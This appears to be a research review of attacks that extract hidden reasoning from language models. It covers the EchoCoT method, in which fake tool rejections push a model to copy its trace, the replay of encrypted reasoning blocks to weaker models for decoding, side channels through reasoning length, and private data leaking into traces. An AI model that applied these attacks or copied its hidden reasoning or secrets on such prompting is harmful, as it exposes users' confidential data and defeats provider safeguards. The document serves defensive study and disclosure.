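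REP gives mixed results on the same comparison. For Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, the exposed text is much closer to the trace behind it than that trace is to one from a normal run, which suggests that these models copied at least some passages. For Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-20b, the exposed text is less similar to its trace than a normal run's trace is, so there is no sign of copying, although a short exact excerpt could also score low. The evidence for Qwen3-14B is also in doubt because its result in the paper's own test across runs is weak.

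Copied passages are also far from complete traces. In the stricter test by Qu and colleagues, REP recovered the trace nearly verbatim on at most 1.9% of the main test questions for any model. Prompting can therefore extract useful reasoning from many models, sometimes including passages of the real trace, but it very rarely recovers the whole trace.

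## Why can tool calls make an agent repeat its reasoning?

Qu and colleagues recovered far more complete reasoning traces than earlier attacks did by asking for them in the middle of a task. The trace is still in the context then, because an agent needs its earlier reasoning to continue after a tool call. Their method, EchoCoT, gives the model a tool for saving notes and uses the tool's results to tell the model that its notes are incomplete.

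### Why the trace is still in the context

Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives the example of a user who asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and how that compares with the monthly average. The model reasons that it should multiply and then query a database, so it calls a calculator. The application then sends the result, 7,500, back to the model along with its reasoning. Without the reasoning, the model would still have the question and the result, but it would have to work out its plan again after every tool call.

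In *Reasoning models*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5, OpenAI similarly tells developers to include all the reasoning since the user's last message when they return a tool result. When the user writes again, the API discards that reasoning and keeps the visible messages. OpenAI also tells developers using its open-weight gpt-oss models to drop earlier reasoning once the model has given a final answer.

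Whether a model keeps its reasoning between requests also depends on which API the developer uses. OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, discards the reasoning after every request, according to company documentation quoted in *Chat Completion API with reasoning Models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The model would then have no earlier reasoning to copy when a tool result arrives. According to the same documentation, most tasks do not suffer from this, but some complex tasks with several tool calls go better when the model keeps its reasoning.

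A model can copy its reasoning trace because the trace is ordinary text. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) explains that special markers separate the reasoning from the answer, and that software sends the text between them to a separate stream. The model puts its reasoning between the markers only because it learned to in training, and no technical barrier stops it from writing the same words in a tool argument.

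### A tool that rejects the model's notes

In EchoCoT, an API customer gives the model a scratchpad tool for notes. The customer asks a question and tells the model to save its reasoning there after solving it. The model reasons in its hidden trace, then calls the scratchpad with an account of that reasoning as the argument.

The model's first account of its reasoning is usually short and polished, so the customer's software returns a tool result that rejects the notes as incomplete and demands the full reasoning. The model's turn has not ended, so its reasoning trace is still in the context when it tries again. The tool rejects the second attempt too, then accepts the third, and the model answers the question.

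The customer can judge how close each attempt came by comparing its length with the API's reasoning token count. If the API reports 2,000 reasoning tokens and the three attempts have 300, 1,500 and 1,960, the customer keeps the third.

Qu and colleagues searched for more effective rejections by having another language model rewrite them repeatedly and keep the versions that brought the extracted text closer to the reported length and the reasoning summary. They ran this search on 540 practice questions for each target model, then used the resulting messages unchanged on new questions.

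Unlike the tool method of Luo and colleagues, EchoCoT leaves hidden reasoning on, so the model has existing reasoning to copy. Ronacher suggests that a custom reasoning tool gets a model to write out its reasoning only when its built-in reasoning is off. EchoCoT's results are evidence against this, at least for the models whose traces researchers can check.

A scratchpad run by another company could in principle expose the reasoning of Maria's assistant in the same way, because that company would receive the tool arguments. But the company would not see the token count, and Qu and colleagues tested only customers attacking their own sessions.

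### Results on models with readable traces

Qu and colleagues tested EchoCoT on 360 new questions from OpenThoughts. The attacker saw the tool arguments, the length of the trace and, in one version, scores based on a summary. The researchers used the real traces only for scoring. This table gives the ASR@90, the share of near-verbatim copies:

| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.5-Plus | GLM-5.2 |
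|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request after the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trace invented from the question, answer and summary | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| REP (worked examples) | 0.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| EchoCoT with hand-written rejections | 36.1% | 1.7% | 20.8% |
| EchoCoT, search guided by length | 50.6% | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| EchoCoT, search guided by length and summary | 66.4% | 30.8% | 41.9% |

Most of the successful copies were almost perfect. With the best version of the attack, 46.1% of all DeepSeek attempts, 22.8% of all Qwen attempts and 31.1% of all GLM attempts passed ASR@99. That is about 70% to 75% of the attempts that passed ASR@90.

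In one case, DeepSeek used 21,106 tokens to reason about a physics question, and the extracted text had 21,109. Only three of its 1,132 lines differed from the original, and only in how mathematical symbols were written.

EchoCoT keeps the best of up to three texts, which gives it a slight advantage over the earlier methods, but one far too small to explain the gap. With a 1.9% chance of success per try, three independent tries would produce at least one success less than 6% of the time.

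The attacker also had somewhat better information than a real customer would. Qu and colleagues counted tokens in the trace and the extracted text with the same tokenizer, and they used summaries 20% to 25% as long as the trace. Those summaries may be more informative than a provider's own.

Qu and colleagues ran each of the 360 questions once, so chance alone could move the 66.4% by about five percentage points either way. The drop for GLM from 20.8% to 16.4% could also be chance, so it is not good evidence that a search guided by length makes the attack less effective.

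### Why the first attempt never works

The trace has to be in the context for EchoCoT to work. When Qu and colleagues removed the trace after the first tool call, the ASR@90 fell to zero for all three models.

But having the trace in the context isn't enough to make a model copy it. The trace is already there when the model writes its first note, yet no model's first notes passed ASR@90. Near-verbatim copies first appeared at the second tool call, after the first rejection. The third call added many more for DeepSeek and GLM, but fewer for Qwen. In a separate test on DeepSeek, allowing a fourth call brought little improvement.

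The model probably first treats the note as an explanation for a reader and writes a tidy summary. It then learns from the rejection that a summary does not complete the task, and copying the trace is the easiest way to produce something fuller. Extra tries alone cannot explain this pattern, because repeating a first attempt that never succeeds would not help.

The wording of the rejection also matters a great deal. On Qwen, the hand-written rejections did no better than REP, while the best version from the search reached 30.8%. An attacker who searched more thoroughly might find wording that achieves a higher rate.

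### Other subjects and longer traces

The searched rejections also worked on question sets that had played no part in the search. Qu and colleagues used 100 questions each from MATH500 (competition mathematics), JEEBench (questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). These are the ASR@90 results for the best version of EchoCoT:

| Target | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
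|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80% | 71% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 19% | 12% | 37% |
| GLM-5.2 | 50% | 50% | 40% |

No earlier method exceeded 5% on any of these sets. DeepSeek and GLM copied least often on programming problems, but Qwen copied most often on them, so programming traces are not harder to extract from every model. The OpenThoughts questions come from nine sources, including biology, chemistry, riddles and programming contests, and DeepSeek's copying rate was at least 55% for each source.

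Trace length made more difference. For DeepSeek traces under 16,000 tokens, the ASR@90 was between 59% and 86%, depending on length. Above 16,000 tokens, it fell to 32%. A longer trace gives the model more opportunities to skip or condense a passage, although the model still repeated some traces of more than 20,000 tokens nearly verbatim.

### How attempts fail

Across all four question sets, each model faced 660 questions. Qu and colleagues sorted the failures by cause:

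| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.5-Plus | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 206 | 481 | 369 |
| Text too short | 45.6% | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Text too long | 26.2% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| Model never called the tool | 20.4% | 5.2% | 8.9% |
| About the right length, but rewritten | 7.8% | 10.6% | 7.3% |

A customer can detect most of these failures without seeing the trace. A missing tool call is obvious, and the customer can use an accurate token count to spot text that is too short or too long. These two kinds of failure make up about nine in ten failures for each model. If the customer discards them, most of the remaining texts are near-verbatim copies.

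Qu and colleagues found that the texts that were too short were attempts to comply, not refusals. Developers who let users read the trace have little reason to train a model to keep it secret, so these results may overstate how readily a closed model would comply.

### Results on five commercial models

Commercial models resisted more, so Qu and colleagues strengthened the injections for them with text that imitates the model's reasoning, and ran a new search for each model. They then tested the models on 400 questions, 100 from each set. The three Google models are from the company's smaller Flash and Flash-Lite lines.

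| Target | Within 10% of reported length | 10% to 30% off | More than 30% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 22.0% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 32.0% | 29.8% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.3% | 10.8% | 67.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 68.5% | 17.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.0% | 65.8% | 16.5% |

In the remaining attempts, the model did not call the tool.

These percentages measure only length, so they can't be compared with the ASR@90 results for the open-weight models. Qu and colleagues published no baseline for the commercial models, so it is unclear how often invented reasoning would have come as close to the reported length.

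The choice of threshold changes which model looks most exposed. Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest share of texts within 10% of the reported length, but 78% of its texts are within 30%, a higher share than for any Gemini model. Typical texts from Sonnet and Opus were about 20% shorter than the reported length, which could reflect a different tokenizer, missing text or both.

The best evidence that the model copied its hidden reasoning comes from a programming problem that Sonnet 4.6 solved. The extracted text and the reasoning summary open with the same lines, word for word. According to Anthropic, the model that does the reasoning never receives the summary, so Sonnet could not have copied the lines from it. The lines in both most likely come from the hidden trace. This is evidence of copying only for the opening of one text, because the rest of the summary is much more condensed.

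The detailed openings of Claude's summaries also make it harder to compare companies. On average, the texts extracted from the two Claude models contained about 83% of the words in their summaries, compared with 44% to 61% for the Gemini models. Gemini's summaries paraphrase the reasoning, so even a perfect copy of the trace would share fewer words with them.

Length is stronger evidence that the extracted text is the model's hidden reasoning when the trace is very long, because a model asked for an explanation would rarely write tens of thousands of tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Flash at a higher reasoning setting, Qu and colleagues extracted 33,463 tokens from a trace with a reported length of 32,948. The self-talk and corrections in the extracted texts are weaker evidence, because the injections contained imitation reasoning that may have led the model to write in that style.

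The tool calls may not be necessary for the two Claude models, which keep their reasoning in the context after the turn ends. Qu and colleagues do not report testing a direct request on these models, so it is unclear how much the tool adds.

None of the five models is from OpenAI. Qu and colleagues also tried EchoCoT on OpenAI's older o4-mini and report failed attempts to recover its trace, though the model revealed text that matched a publicly reported system prompt. In one output, o4-mini identified the tool result as a malicious injection and wrote that it had to refuse.

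### Does the attack still work?

Qu and colleagues reported the attack to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Their paper mentions no reply or fix, so it is unknown whether EchoCoT still works on the five commercial models. Qu and colleagues plan to publish the full attack for the models with readable traces, but will share the versions for commercial models only with researchers who ask. Anyone who wants to check the commercial results independently will need to request those versions or run a new search.

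Anthropic introduced refusals on six newer models that seem to cover this kind of request. The listed triggers include requests for the model's private notes and for a running log or verbatim copy of its reasoning. Anthropic warns developers that the triggering wording may be in a tool description, which is where a customer would describe a scratchpad. It also charges for these refusals even when the model produces no output, to make large-scale attempts more expensive.

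The six models do not include Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, and Qu and colleagues tested none of the six. The closest evidence is that Claude Opus 5 refused to use Luo and colleagues' reasoning tool. Using that tool meant writing new working, so the refusal does not show that Opus 5 would resist repeated rejections from a scratchpad.

Another safeguard probably has less effect on EchoCoT. Anthropic now checks that encrypted reasoning comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it, which stops customers from moving reasoning into an altered conversation. EchoCoT leaves the earlier conversation unchanged and adds a tool result at the end, as an ordinary agent does.

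## How did encrypted reasoning become readable?

Until the summer of 2026, customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could take an encrypted reasoning block out of the conversation that produced it and send it to a different model from the same provider. Panfilov and colleagues used this to read the hidden reasoning of strong models without breaking the encryption. They sent the block to a weaker model, the provider's server decrypted it as usual, and the weaker model wrote out the contents.

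### Why customers hold reasoning they cannot read

A provider could keep the reasoning on its own servers, but many API requests are stateless, meaning the server does not store the conversation between requests. The customer's software then has to send the whole conversation back each time, including the reasoning.

In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green lists cases in which customers have to store the conversation themselves, including when they run tool loops, when their applications manage their own conversations, and when they do not allow the provider to retain their data. Having customers store it also saves the provider the cost of storage.

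Customers therefore store text that the provider does not want them to read or edit. A model treats the reasoning in a block as its own, so a customer who could edit the block could steer what the model does next.

Willison (2026) published an example of the response a customer receives after asking GPT-5.6 Luna a short arithmetic question. In OpenAI's response, the field for the reasoning text is empty, and the field for the encrypted reasoning holds a long string of letters and digits. Anthropic puts its encrypted reasoning in a field called "signature", although Green found no digital signature there.

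No provider had published a detailed description of its encryption by July 2026. Green, and Panfilov and colleagues, worked out what they could from the format of the encrypted blocks and from how the API responded when they changed or moved a block.

### What authenticated encryption guarantees

The blocks appear to use authenticated encryption with associated data, a standard method that both hides a text and protects it against changes. The provider encrypts the reasoning with a secret key and then computes an authentication tag, a short code that depends on everything in the block:

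tag = MAC(key, nonce, associated data, ciphertext)

MAC stands for message authentication code. The nonce is a number that should never repeat under the same key. The associated data is information that the tag protects but the encryption does not hide, such as the format version.

When a block comes back, the server recomputes the tag and rejects the block if the two tags don't match. Changing the block and producing a matching tag requires the key, so a match shows that someone with the key made exactly this block.

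But a copy of a valid block is also valid. The server can use the tag to check that a block is unaltered, but not whether it belongs to the account that sent it, the current conversation or the model about to read it. To check ownership, the provider has to put details such as the account number in the associated data and compare them with those of the sender.

### What Green found in May 2026

Green discovered the blocks when an agent he was setting up returned an error about a signature in Claude's reasoning. In a post dated 29 May 2026, he described two sets of tests on OpenAI and Anthropic.

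In the first, he looked for ways to misuse the blocks themselves. Any change to the protected parts of a block produced an error, but both APIs accepted unmodified blocks in the wrong order, in other sessions and in other accounts. OpenAI's API also accepted blocks from other models, but he had less success moving blocks between Claude models.

Green concluded that each provider was probably using a single global key for all its customers. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because a server could also use a separate key for each account and look up the right one when a block arrived. Either way, the server did not check whether the block belonged to the sender. A global key matters most to customers who forbid the provider from retaining data, since one rarely changed key would then protect everyone's reasoning.

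An API can accept a block without the model using it, so Green also tested whether models read the blocks he moved. He usually saw no effect. But in one case, he took a block from a GPT-5.5 session that had reasoned about a social security number and sent it to a new session in another account. The same number appeared in the answer, although he hadn't asked for it.

He could not turn this into a reliable attack. When he told a model to think about a secret and keep it out of its answer, the model mostly obeyed, even after he moved the block to a new session. He suspected that some prompt would extract the block's contents, and published his findings partly so that someone else could look for it.

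### Learning a secret from the amount of reasoning

Green's second set of tests used side channels, which are signals that reveal something about hidden data without exposing it. Such signals include the token count, the response time, and the length of a block, because the ciphertext grows with the reasoning.

Suppose an application's instructions contain a secret that the model must not reveal. An attacker asks the model to do a short calculation if the first bit of the secret is 0 and a very long one if it is 1, and to give the same visible answer in both cases. The model never states the secret, but the amount of reasoning shows which calculation it did. Green tried this on an eight-bit secret, with ten trials for each bit. Response times gave a similar signal to the lengths of the encrypted reasoning blocks, so the method could work in a chat window where the attacker never sees those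 blocks.

The method reveals only one bit at a time, so it is too slow to copy a long trace, but it could reveal a short password. Better encryption would not prevent this, because the leak comes from the amount of work the model does. Green's only suggestion was that models check a request before reasoning about it, but he pointed out that the check might itself require reasoning.

### The providers' first response

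Green reported both results to OpenAI and Anthropic before publishing them. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce his findings, and he sent his scripts too late to change that. Anthropic told him it saw no security implications in the replays or the side channels but might add a warning to its developer documentation.

Panfilov and colleagues write that "the providers" acknowledged no security implications, but in Green's account only Anthropic took that position. Green called Anthropic's decision fine given his evidence, which did not show that anyone could reliably read a block. He still advised both companies to stop blocks from working in other sessions and accounts before someone found a use for them. Panfilov and colleagues found a use within weeks, and on 11 August Green added a note to his post saying they had built a working attack.

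### How a weaker model read out a stronger model's block

The attack takes two requests. In the first, the customer asks a strong model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary question and receives an answer and an encrypted block of reasoning. In the second, the customer sends the block to a weaker model from the same provider, placed so that the weaker model treats the reasoning as its own, and asks for a transcript of it. The server decrypts the block before passing it to the weaker model, which returns the transcript as visible text.

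The customer asks the strong model an ordinary question and never requests its reasoning, so neither the model's training to refuse such requests nor monitoring of its traffic has any effect. A direct attack would have to get past the model's refusals and any filters on its input and output.

Panfilov and colleagues used the weakest suitable model from each provider for decoding. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the easiest to use, and one fixed prompt worked for every block in their main test. GPT-5.6 Luna was more resistant, so the researchers had to vary the prompt between blocks and make several attempts.

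The attack depends on the second model being able to read the first one's blocks. The researchers tested six models from each provider in July 2026:

| Provider | Which blocks other models could read | Model used for decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All six models could read each other's blocks, except that only Fable 5 could read Fable 5's | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| OpenAI | The three GPT-5.6 models could read blocks from all six; GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini could read only their own | GPT-5.6 Luna |
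| Google | All six models could read each other's blocks | Gemini Robotics 1.6 |

Fable 5 could read blocks from the other Claude models, but no weaker model could read Fable 5's blocks, so this attack could not extract its reasoning. This exception also shows that Anthropic could already restrict one model's reasoning to that model while leaving the others' blocks readable across models.

The results for the other Claude models differ from those of Green, who had trouble moving blocks between them in May. Anthropic may have changed its API in the meantime, or Green's tests may have missed combinations that worked.

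### How complete the decoded traces were

Panfilov and colleagues compared token counts for 17 models on 120 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. For all three providers, the median ratio of decoded length to reported length was 1.00, and 82% to 89% of the traces were within 5% of the original length. The decoded text was about five times as long as the provider's summary.

These matches are much closer than EchoCoT's on commercial models, where at most 36.5% of texts were within 10% of the reported length. The public tokenizer that Qu and colleagues had to use may explain part of the difference, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the replay attack recovered whole traces much more often.

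The researchers limited generation to 12,000 tokens, so the Codeforces test did not cover very long traces. They call the weaker models "fuzzy" decoders because a model copying text can change a word or tidy a sentence without changing the length much.

The style of the decoded text is some evidence that it was not heavily tidied. Willison quotes GPT-5.5's reasoning about the design of a web page, and the quoted text is in note form, with most of the small words missing. A weaker model inventing an explanation would more likely have written full sentences.

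Panfilov and colleagues estimate that Claude Haiku 4.5 could decode 10,000 traces for about $720, or roughly 7 cents each, assuming 12,000 input and 12,000 output tokens per trace. The estimate leaves out what the customer pays to generate the reasoning with the strong model. An attacker who collected blocks from other people's published logs would avoid that cost.

Panfilov and colleagues used replayed blocks to copy reasoning for distillation, recover secrets from public logs, obtain harmful information from the reasoning behind harmless answers, and plant hidden instructions in other people's sessions.

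### What each repair would cost

The most thorough change Panfilov and colleagues propose is to store the reasoning on the provider's servers. The customer would receive only a random identifier, which the server would use to look up the reasoning. A published log would then contain no ciphertext to decode. The provider would have to pay for storage and run a more complicated API, and it could not offer this to customers who forbid it to retain their data. The server would also have to check who sent each identifier and which model was about to read the reasoning. Otherwise, an attacker could replay the identifier in place of the encrypted block.

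A simpler repair is to add the user's account number to the associated data. If Tom found a block from Maria's assistant in a public log and sent it from his own account, the server would detect the mismatch and reject it. The provider would not need to store anything. The main drawback is that colleagues with different accounts could no longer continue a shared session with its reasoning intact. This repair also would not stop customers from decoding their own blocks, because their account numbers would match.

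To stop those customers, the provider can bind a block to its conversation. The server computes a hash (a short fingerprint of a text) from the prompt and earlier messages, and includes the hash when computing the tag. If a customer moves the block into a new conversation, the hash no longer matches.

Developers have good reasons to change a conversation. They may fork it to try two approaches from the same point, switch to a cheaper model halfway through, or compact it by replacing old messages with a summary. An encrypted reasoning block tied to the exact text before it would stop working after many of these changes.

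### Linking the blocks in a chain

Panfilov and colleagues therefore suggest tying each block only to its user, its session and the block just before it. In simplified notation, the server would compute a link for each new block:

link for block n + 1 = H(user ID, session ID, H(block n, salt₂), salt₁)

H is a hash function, and the salts are extra values that make the hashes harder to guess. The link goes into the new block's associated data. An attacker who copied a single block could not use it alone, because the server would also require the block before it.

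Compaction is still a problem for a simple chain, because removing one block changes every link after it. The researchers propose a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many blocks step by step into a single root hash. If the provider keeps the root, it can still verify the remaining blocks after a customer deletes others. The provider would have to store a little data for each session, so the API would no longer be completely stateless.

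The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who has the entire conversation can still get around the chain by replaying it all, in sequence, to a weaker model that accepts the blocks. Customers always have their own conversations in full, so the chain makes the attack more expensive for them but doesn't prevent it.

The proposal would also bar the server from accepting the same block twice, even within one session. Taken literally, this rule would break ordinary agents, because their software resends the same earlier reasoning with every tool result. The provider would need a way to tell a normal repeat from a replay.

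### Separating models and retiring keys

Rejecting blocks from other models would stop customers from choosing a weaker model to do the decoding, which the chain still allows. But an agent would lose its reasoning whenever the developer switched models or the provider redirected a request to another model. The strong model would then have to work out its plan again or continue from the visible messages alone.

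None of these checks protects blocks already in public logs, since those blocks contain no account or session information to check. To protect those, the provider has to retire the old keys and refuse every block encrypted with them. This makes the blocks permanently unreadable through the API, but customers can no longer resume old sessions with the reasoning intact.

Companies may have large archives of paused work, so Panfilov and colleagues suggest a transition period in which the server accepts both old and new blocks. During that period, customers could prove that they own a session and have the provider reissue its blocks. However, attackers could keep decoding old blocks until the period ended.

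When many customers share one key, the provider must also never reuse a nonce, because reuse can weaken the encryption. Green thought the 12-byte values in Anthropic's blocks were probably a little short for this.

Providers could avoid most of this work by deleting the reasoning after each turn and never returning it. The model would then lose its earlier reasoning when the user sent a new message, as some older models do.

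The providers seem to have chosen binding. According to Panfilov and colleagues, the fixes included adding session details to the block so that it works only in its original conversation and with the model that produced it.

### Why a model can still repeat its own reasoning

Even with perfect binding, the model must be able to read the reasoning to continue from it. The server decrypts the block before each step, so the model can still copy the text into its output.

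Qu and colleagues made models do this between tool calls, in the conversation where the reasoning began. Every check on the block would pass there, because the account, session and model are all correct.

Encryption protects a block on the customer's computer, and binding controls where the customer can use it. Neither controls what the model writes after reading the block, so the provider also has to rely on refusal training and output filters. Panfilov and colleagues describe encrypted reasoning as at best "semi-hidden" for this reason and advise users never to treat the blocks as safe storage for confidential data.

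### Which routes are closed

Panfilov and colleagues ran their tests in early July 2026 and reported the attack to Microsoft, Hugging Face and the model providers before publishing it. All the providers acknowledged the report, and by August the attack no longer worked on their APIs.

In September, however, Javaheri and colleagues reported using a variant of it to extract traces from GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two accounts are compatible because Javaheri and colleagues sent all their requests through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which also offers these models and was still unpatched when they wrote their paper. Panfilov co-wrote both papers.

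Javaheri and colleagues do not say when they ran their experiments, but they must have extracted the traces between early July and September, when their paper appeared. They left out Gemini because Google had already fixed the flaw, and the attack still worked on Gemini in early July. They therefore collected their data after the first fixes.

The lengths matched closely for these traces, but this was an easier test than the one on Codeforces problems because most of the traces were short. The median trace for Sonnet 4.6 was 175 reasoning tokens at its normal setting and 430 at its highest.

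The paper also does not show whether Azure's models would accept a block from a log made with Anthropic's or OpenAI's own API, because both the original questions and the decoding requests went through Azure. Javaheri and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft before submitting their paper, which does not mention a fix.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* describes a second gap, this one in OpenAI's own API, which Xint, a company that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities, discovered in August 2026. The API can compact a long conversation by having a model compress it into a new encrypted item. OpenAI's August fixes stopped models from reading reasoning blocks that another model had produced, but they did not cover compaction, which ran on the same model that had produced the reasoning.

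Xint got GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning into a compacted item, which two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, could read and repeat. The company says this worked at every level of reasoning effort it tested. OpenAI had restricted the original block, but the compacted item could still carry the same reasoning to other models. A complete fix therefore has to cover every encrypted item that a model can copy its reasoning into.

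According to Xint, OpenAI fixed the compaction flaw on 23 October 2026 and paid a $6,000 bounty. Xint published its findings three days later. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI had announced on 30 September that it had broken up an attempt by people other than researchers to extract hidden reasoning from its models.

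## What private data do reasoning traces give away, and does redaction help?

An attacker who reads a reasoning trace can often learn personal data about the user, because models copy details from the context into their reasoning. They do this even when their instructions forbid it, and sometimes because a user has asked them to remove those details. Researchers have tried to keep personal data out of traces and to delete it afterwards. Most of these methods reduce leaks without stopping them, and some make the model less useful.

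### Why private data ends up in the trace

Suppose a restaurant asks Maria's assistant for her age while the assistant is booking a table. The assistant should decline, because the restaurant doesn't need to know. While deciding this, the model is likely to look up her age and write in its reasoning trace that she is 41 and that it should not tell the restaurant. The trace then contains her age, even though the restaurant never receives it.

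In *Leaky Thoughts*, Tommaso Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) examined 100 traces containing private data and recorded why each leak occurred. Recalling a single detail, as in the example of Maria's age, accounted for 74.8% of the recorded causes, recalling several details for 16.5%, and referring to the user by name while reasoning for 6.8%. They compare the effect to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant.

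A request to remove private data can have the same effect, because the model has to find the data first. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (Das, Chintha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from gpt-oss-20b. The user wanted a public announcement of an employee's promotion without his name, staff number or email address. The announcement had placeholders for these details, but the trace repeated all three while the model worked out what to replace.

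Panfilov and colleagues found the same behaviour in published agent sessions. When a user asked GPT-5.2 Codex to prepare a code repository for publication, the model listed the API keys it had to delete in its hidden reasoning. This happened repeatedly when users asked for a conversation to be cleaned up. The model reread the whole history and restated each sensitive value, so the user got a log that looked clean and a new copy of the secrets in a reasoning block they could not read.

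Reasoning traces can leak private data without an attack. Das and colleagues point out that companies often store traces in logs and analytics systems or show them in developer dashboards, so employees may see personal details that the final answer left out.

### How often models ignore the instruction

Green and colleagues built the AirGapAgent-R test from 20 invented user profiles. Each profile has 26 fields, such as name, age and health conditions, and the test covers eight situations, such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment. Each of the 4,160 questions is about whether to share one field in one situation. The researchers instructed the models to write placeholders in their reasoning instead of real personal values, then used GPT-4o-mini to search the traces and answers for personal data.

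The researchers tested 13 open models with between 8 billion and more than 600 billion parameters, eight of them reasoning models. The share of traces with at least one real value ranged from 19.1% for s1-32B to 78.0% for s1.1-32B, and was between 49% and 55% for the other six reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 used placeholders most often, in 5.4% of its traces, and no other model did so in more than 1.2%.

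These rates measure how often a model broke the rule about its reasoning, and breaking it is not always harmful. For instance, telling a doctor Maria's age is fine, but writing it in the trace still counts as a violation. The gap between s1 and s1.1 suggests that training matters a great deal, because the models have the same size and base model.

Newer models still leak private data in their reasoning, though some do so much less. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested whether models would reveal protected records about other people. Across four model families, 3% to 49% of complete replies had protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely exposed records in its answers, but it exposed them in 50% of its replies when the traces were included, compared with only 3% for Gemma 4 31B.

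Turning reasoning on can reduce leaks in a model's answers but still expose more data overall. With reasoning on, the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that contained a leak fell from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies had a leak in the trace, the answer or both.

### How the data gets from the trace into the answer

Models sometimes put their reasoning in the answer by accident. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 correctly declined to share a user's age, then started reasoning again in the visible answer and stated the age. Green and colleagues searched answers for phrases that typically open a trace and found them in 5.55% of answers on average. The rate was 6.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 26.4% for s1.

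They also tried a simple prompt injection, adding an instruction at the end of the prompt to repeat the reasoning. For comparison, they used a similar instruction to extract the system prompt. The extracted reasoning contained at least one private field that was missing from the extracted prompt in 24.7% of cases on average, and in 49.5% of cases for s1.1.

The 24.7% therefore measures how often attacking the reasoning gave the attacker something beyond the extracted prompt. The injection may have moved reasoning into the answer more often, since traces that only repeated fields from that prompt did not count. The figure is also a poor guide to how much of each trace leaked, though a single line is enough for an attacker who wants Maria's address.

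All the models in this test were open, and the instruction was in the prompt itself, so the result is not evidence that an email from Tom could do the same to a commercial assistant.

### What longer reasoning does

Green and colleagues controlled the length of the reasoning trace to test whether more reasoning leads to more leaks. When a model's reasoning was about to end too early, they replaced the ending with a word such as "Wait", which made the model continue. They tested three models on 640 questions and ran each test three times.

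Raising the limit from 175 to 1,050 tokens increased the share of answers without an inappropriate disclosure by 9.85 percentage points on average, but it also increased the share of traces with private data by 12.35 points. Two of the three models became less useful, by 7.8 and 3.5 points, because they also withheld data that they should have shared. The third, QwQ-32B, stayed about as useful.

The researchers think that each "Wait" made the model less confident in its decision and more cautious. Maria's assistant might then tell the restaurant less while writing more about her in its trace. However, the method forces a model to continue past the point where it would have stopped, so a model that reasons at length without being forced to may behave differently.

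Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, found a different pattern with limits of up to 1,035 tokens. Most models leaked much more as soon as they could reason at all, and extra tokens then made little difference. But the leak rate of OpenAI's o3 rose from nearly zero to 53% as the limit increased. Many of o3's shorter responses broke off before it had finished, which probably explains much of the rise.

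### Private facts that no single tool reveals

An agent can also work out private facts that nobody gave it. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu et al., 2025) describes an assistant that prepares an expense report for the user's manager. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, and the calendar has a matching lunch. The contact list identifies the other guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and the search history includes a query about non-compete agreements. Together, these records suggest that the user is looking for a new job, and the assistant includes this inference in the report.

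Their benchmark has 1,000 invented tasks of this kind. Each one has a harmless request that needs two to five tool results, and a sensitive conclusion that follows only when the model combines them. No attacker is involved, and the tools return fixed records. The researchers ran four models with reasoning switched on and checked the trace and the final answer of each run separately, which gave 4,000 pairs:

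| | Answer leaks the conclusion | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Trace leaks the conclusion | 2,855 | 440 |
| Trace does not | 402 | 303 |

The answer omitted the sensitive conclusion in 743 cases, but in 440 of those (59%) the trace still contained it. Checking only answers would miss these leaks, and cleaning only traces would miss the 402 cases in which the conclusion first appeared in the answer.

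The leak rate in traces was 81.6% for Qwen3-32B, 89.8% for GLM-5.1, 90.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 67.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google shows only summaries of Gemini's reasoning, so the Gemini figure probably measures leaks in the summaries and may understate how often the full trace leaks.

Two language models assigned these labels, one as judge and the other as reviewer. When people checked a sample covering 30% of the benchmark, they agreed with 90.3% of the decisions about task completion and leakage. The trace-only and answer-only cases each make up about a tenth of the pairs, so labelling errors could account for a fair number of them. The difference between 440 and 402 is also too small to show that either channel is worse. Because the researchers designed every task to contain a sensitive conclusion, the rates do not measure how often ordinary assistants reveal one.

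### A summary can repeat a password

Providers could protect private data by showing a summary of the reasoning instead of the trace, but only if the summary leaves the data out. Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* with the PasswordEval benchmark. In each of its 500 scenarios, the system prompt contains a password and a piece of confidential information. The model should reveal the information only to a user who gives the password, and should never reveal the password itself.

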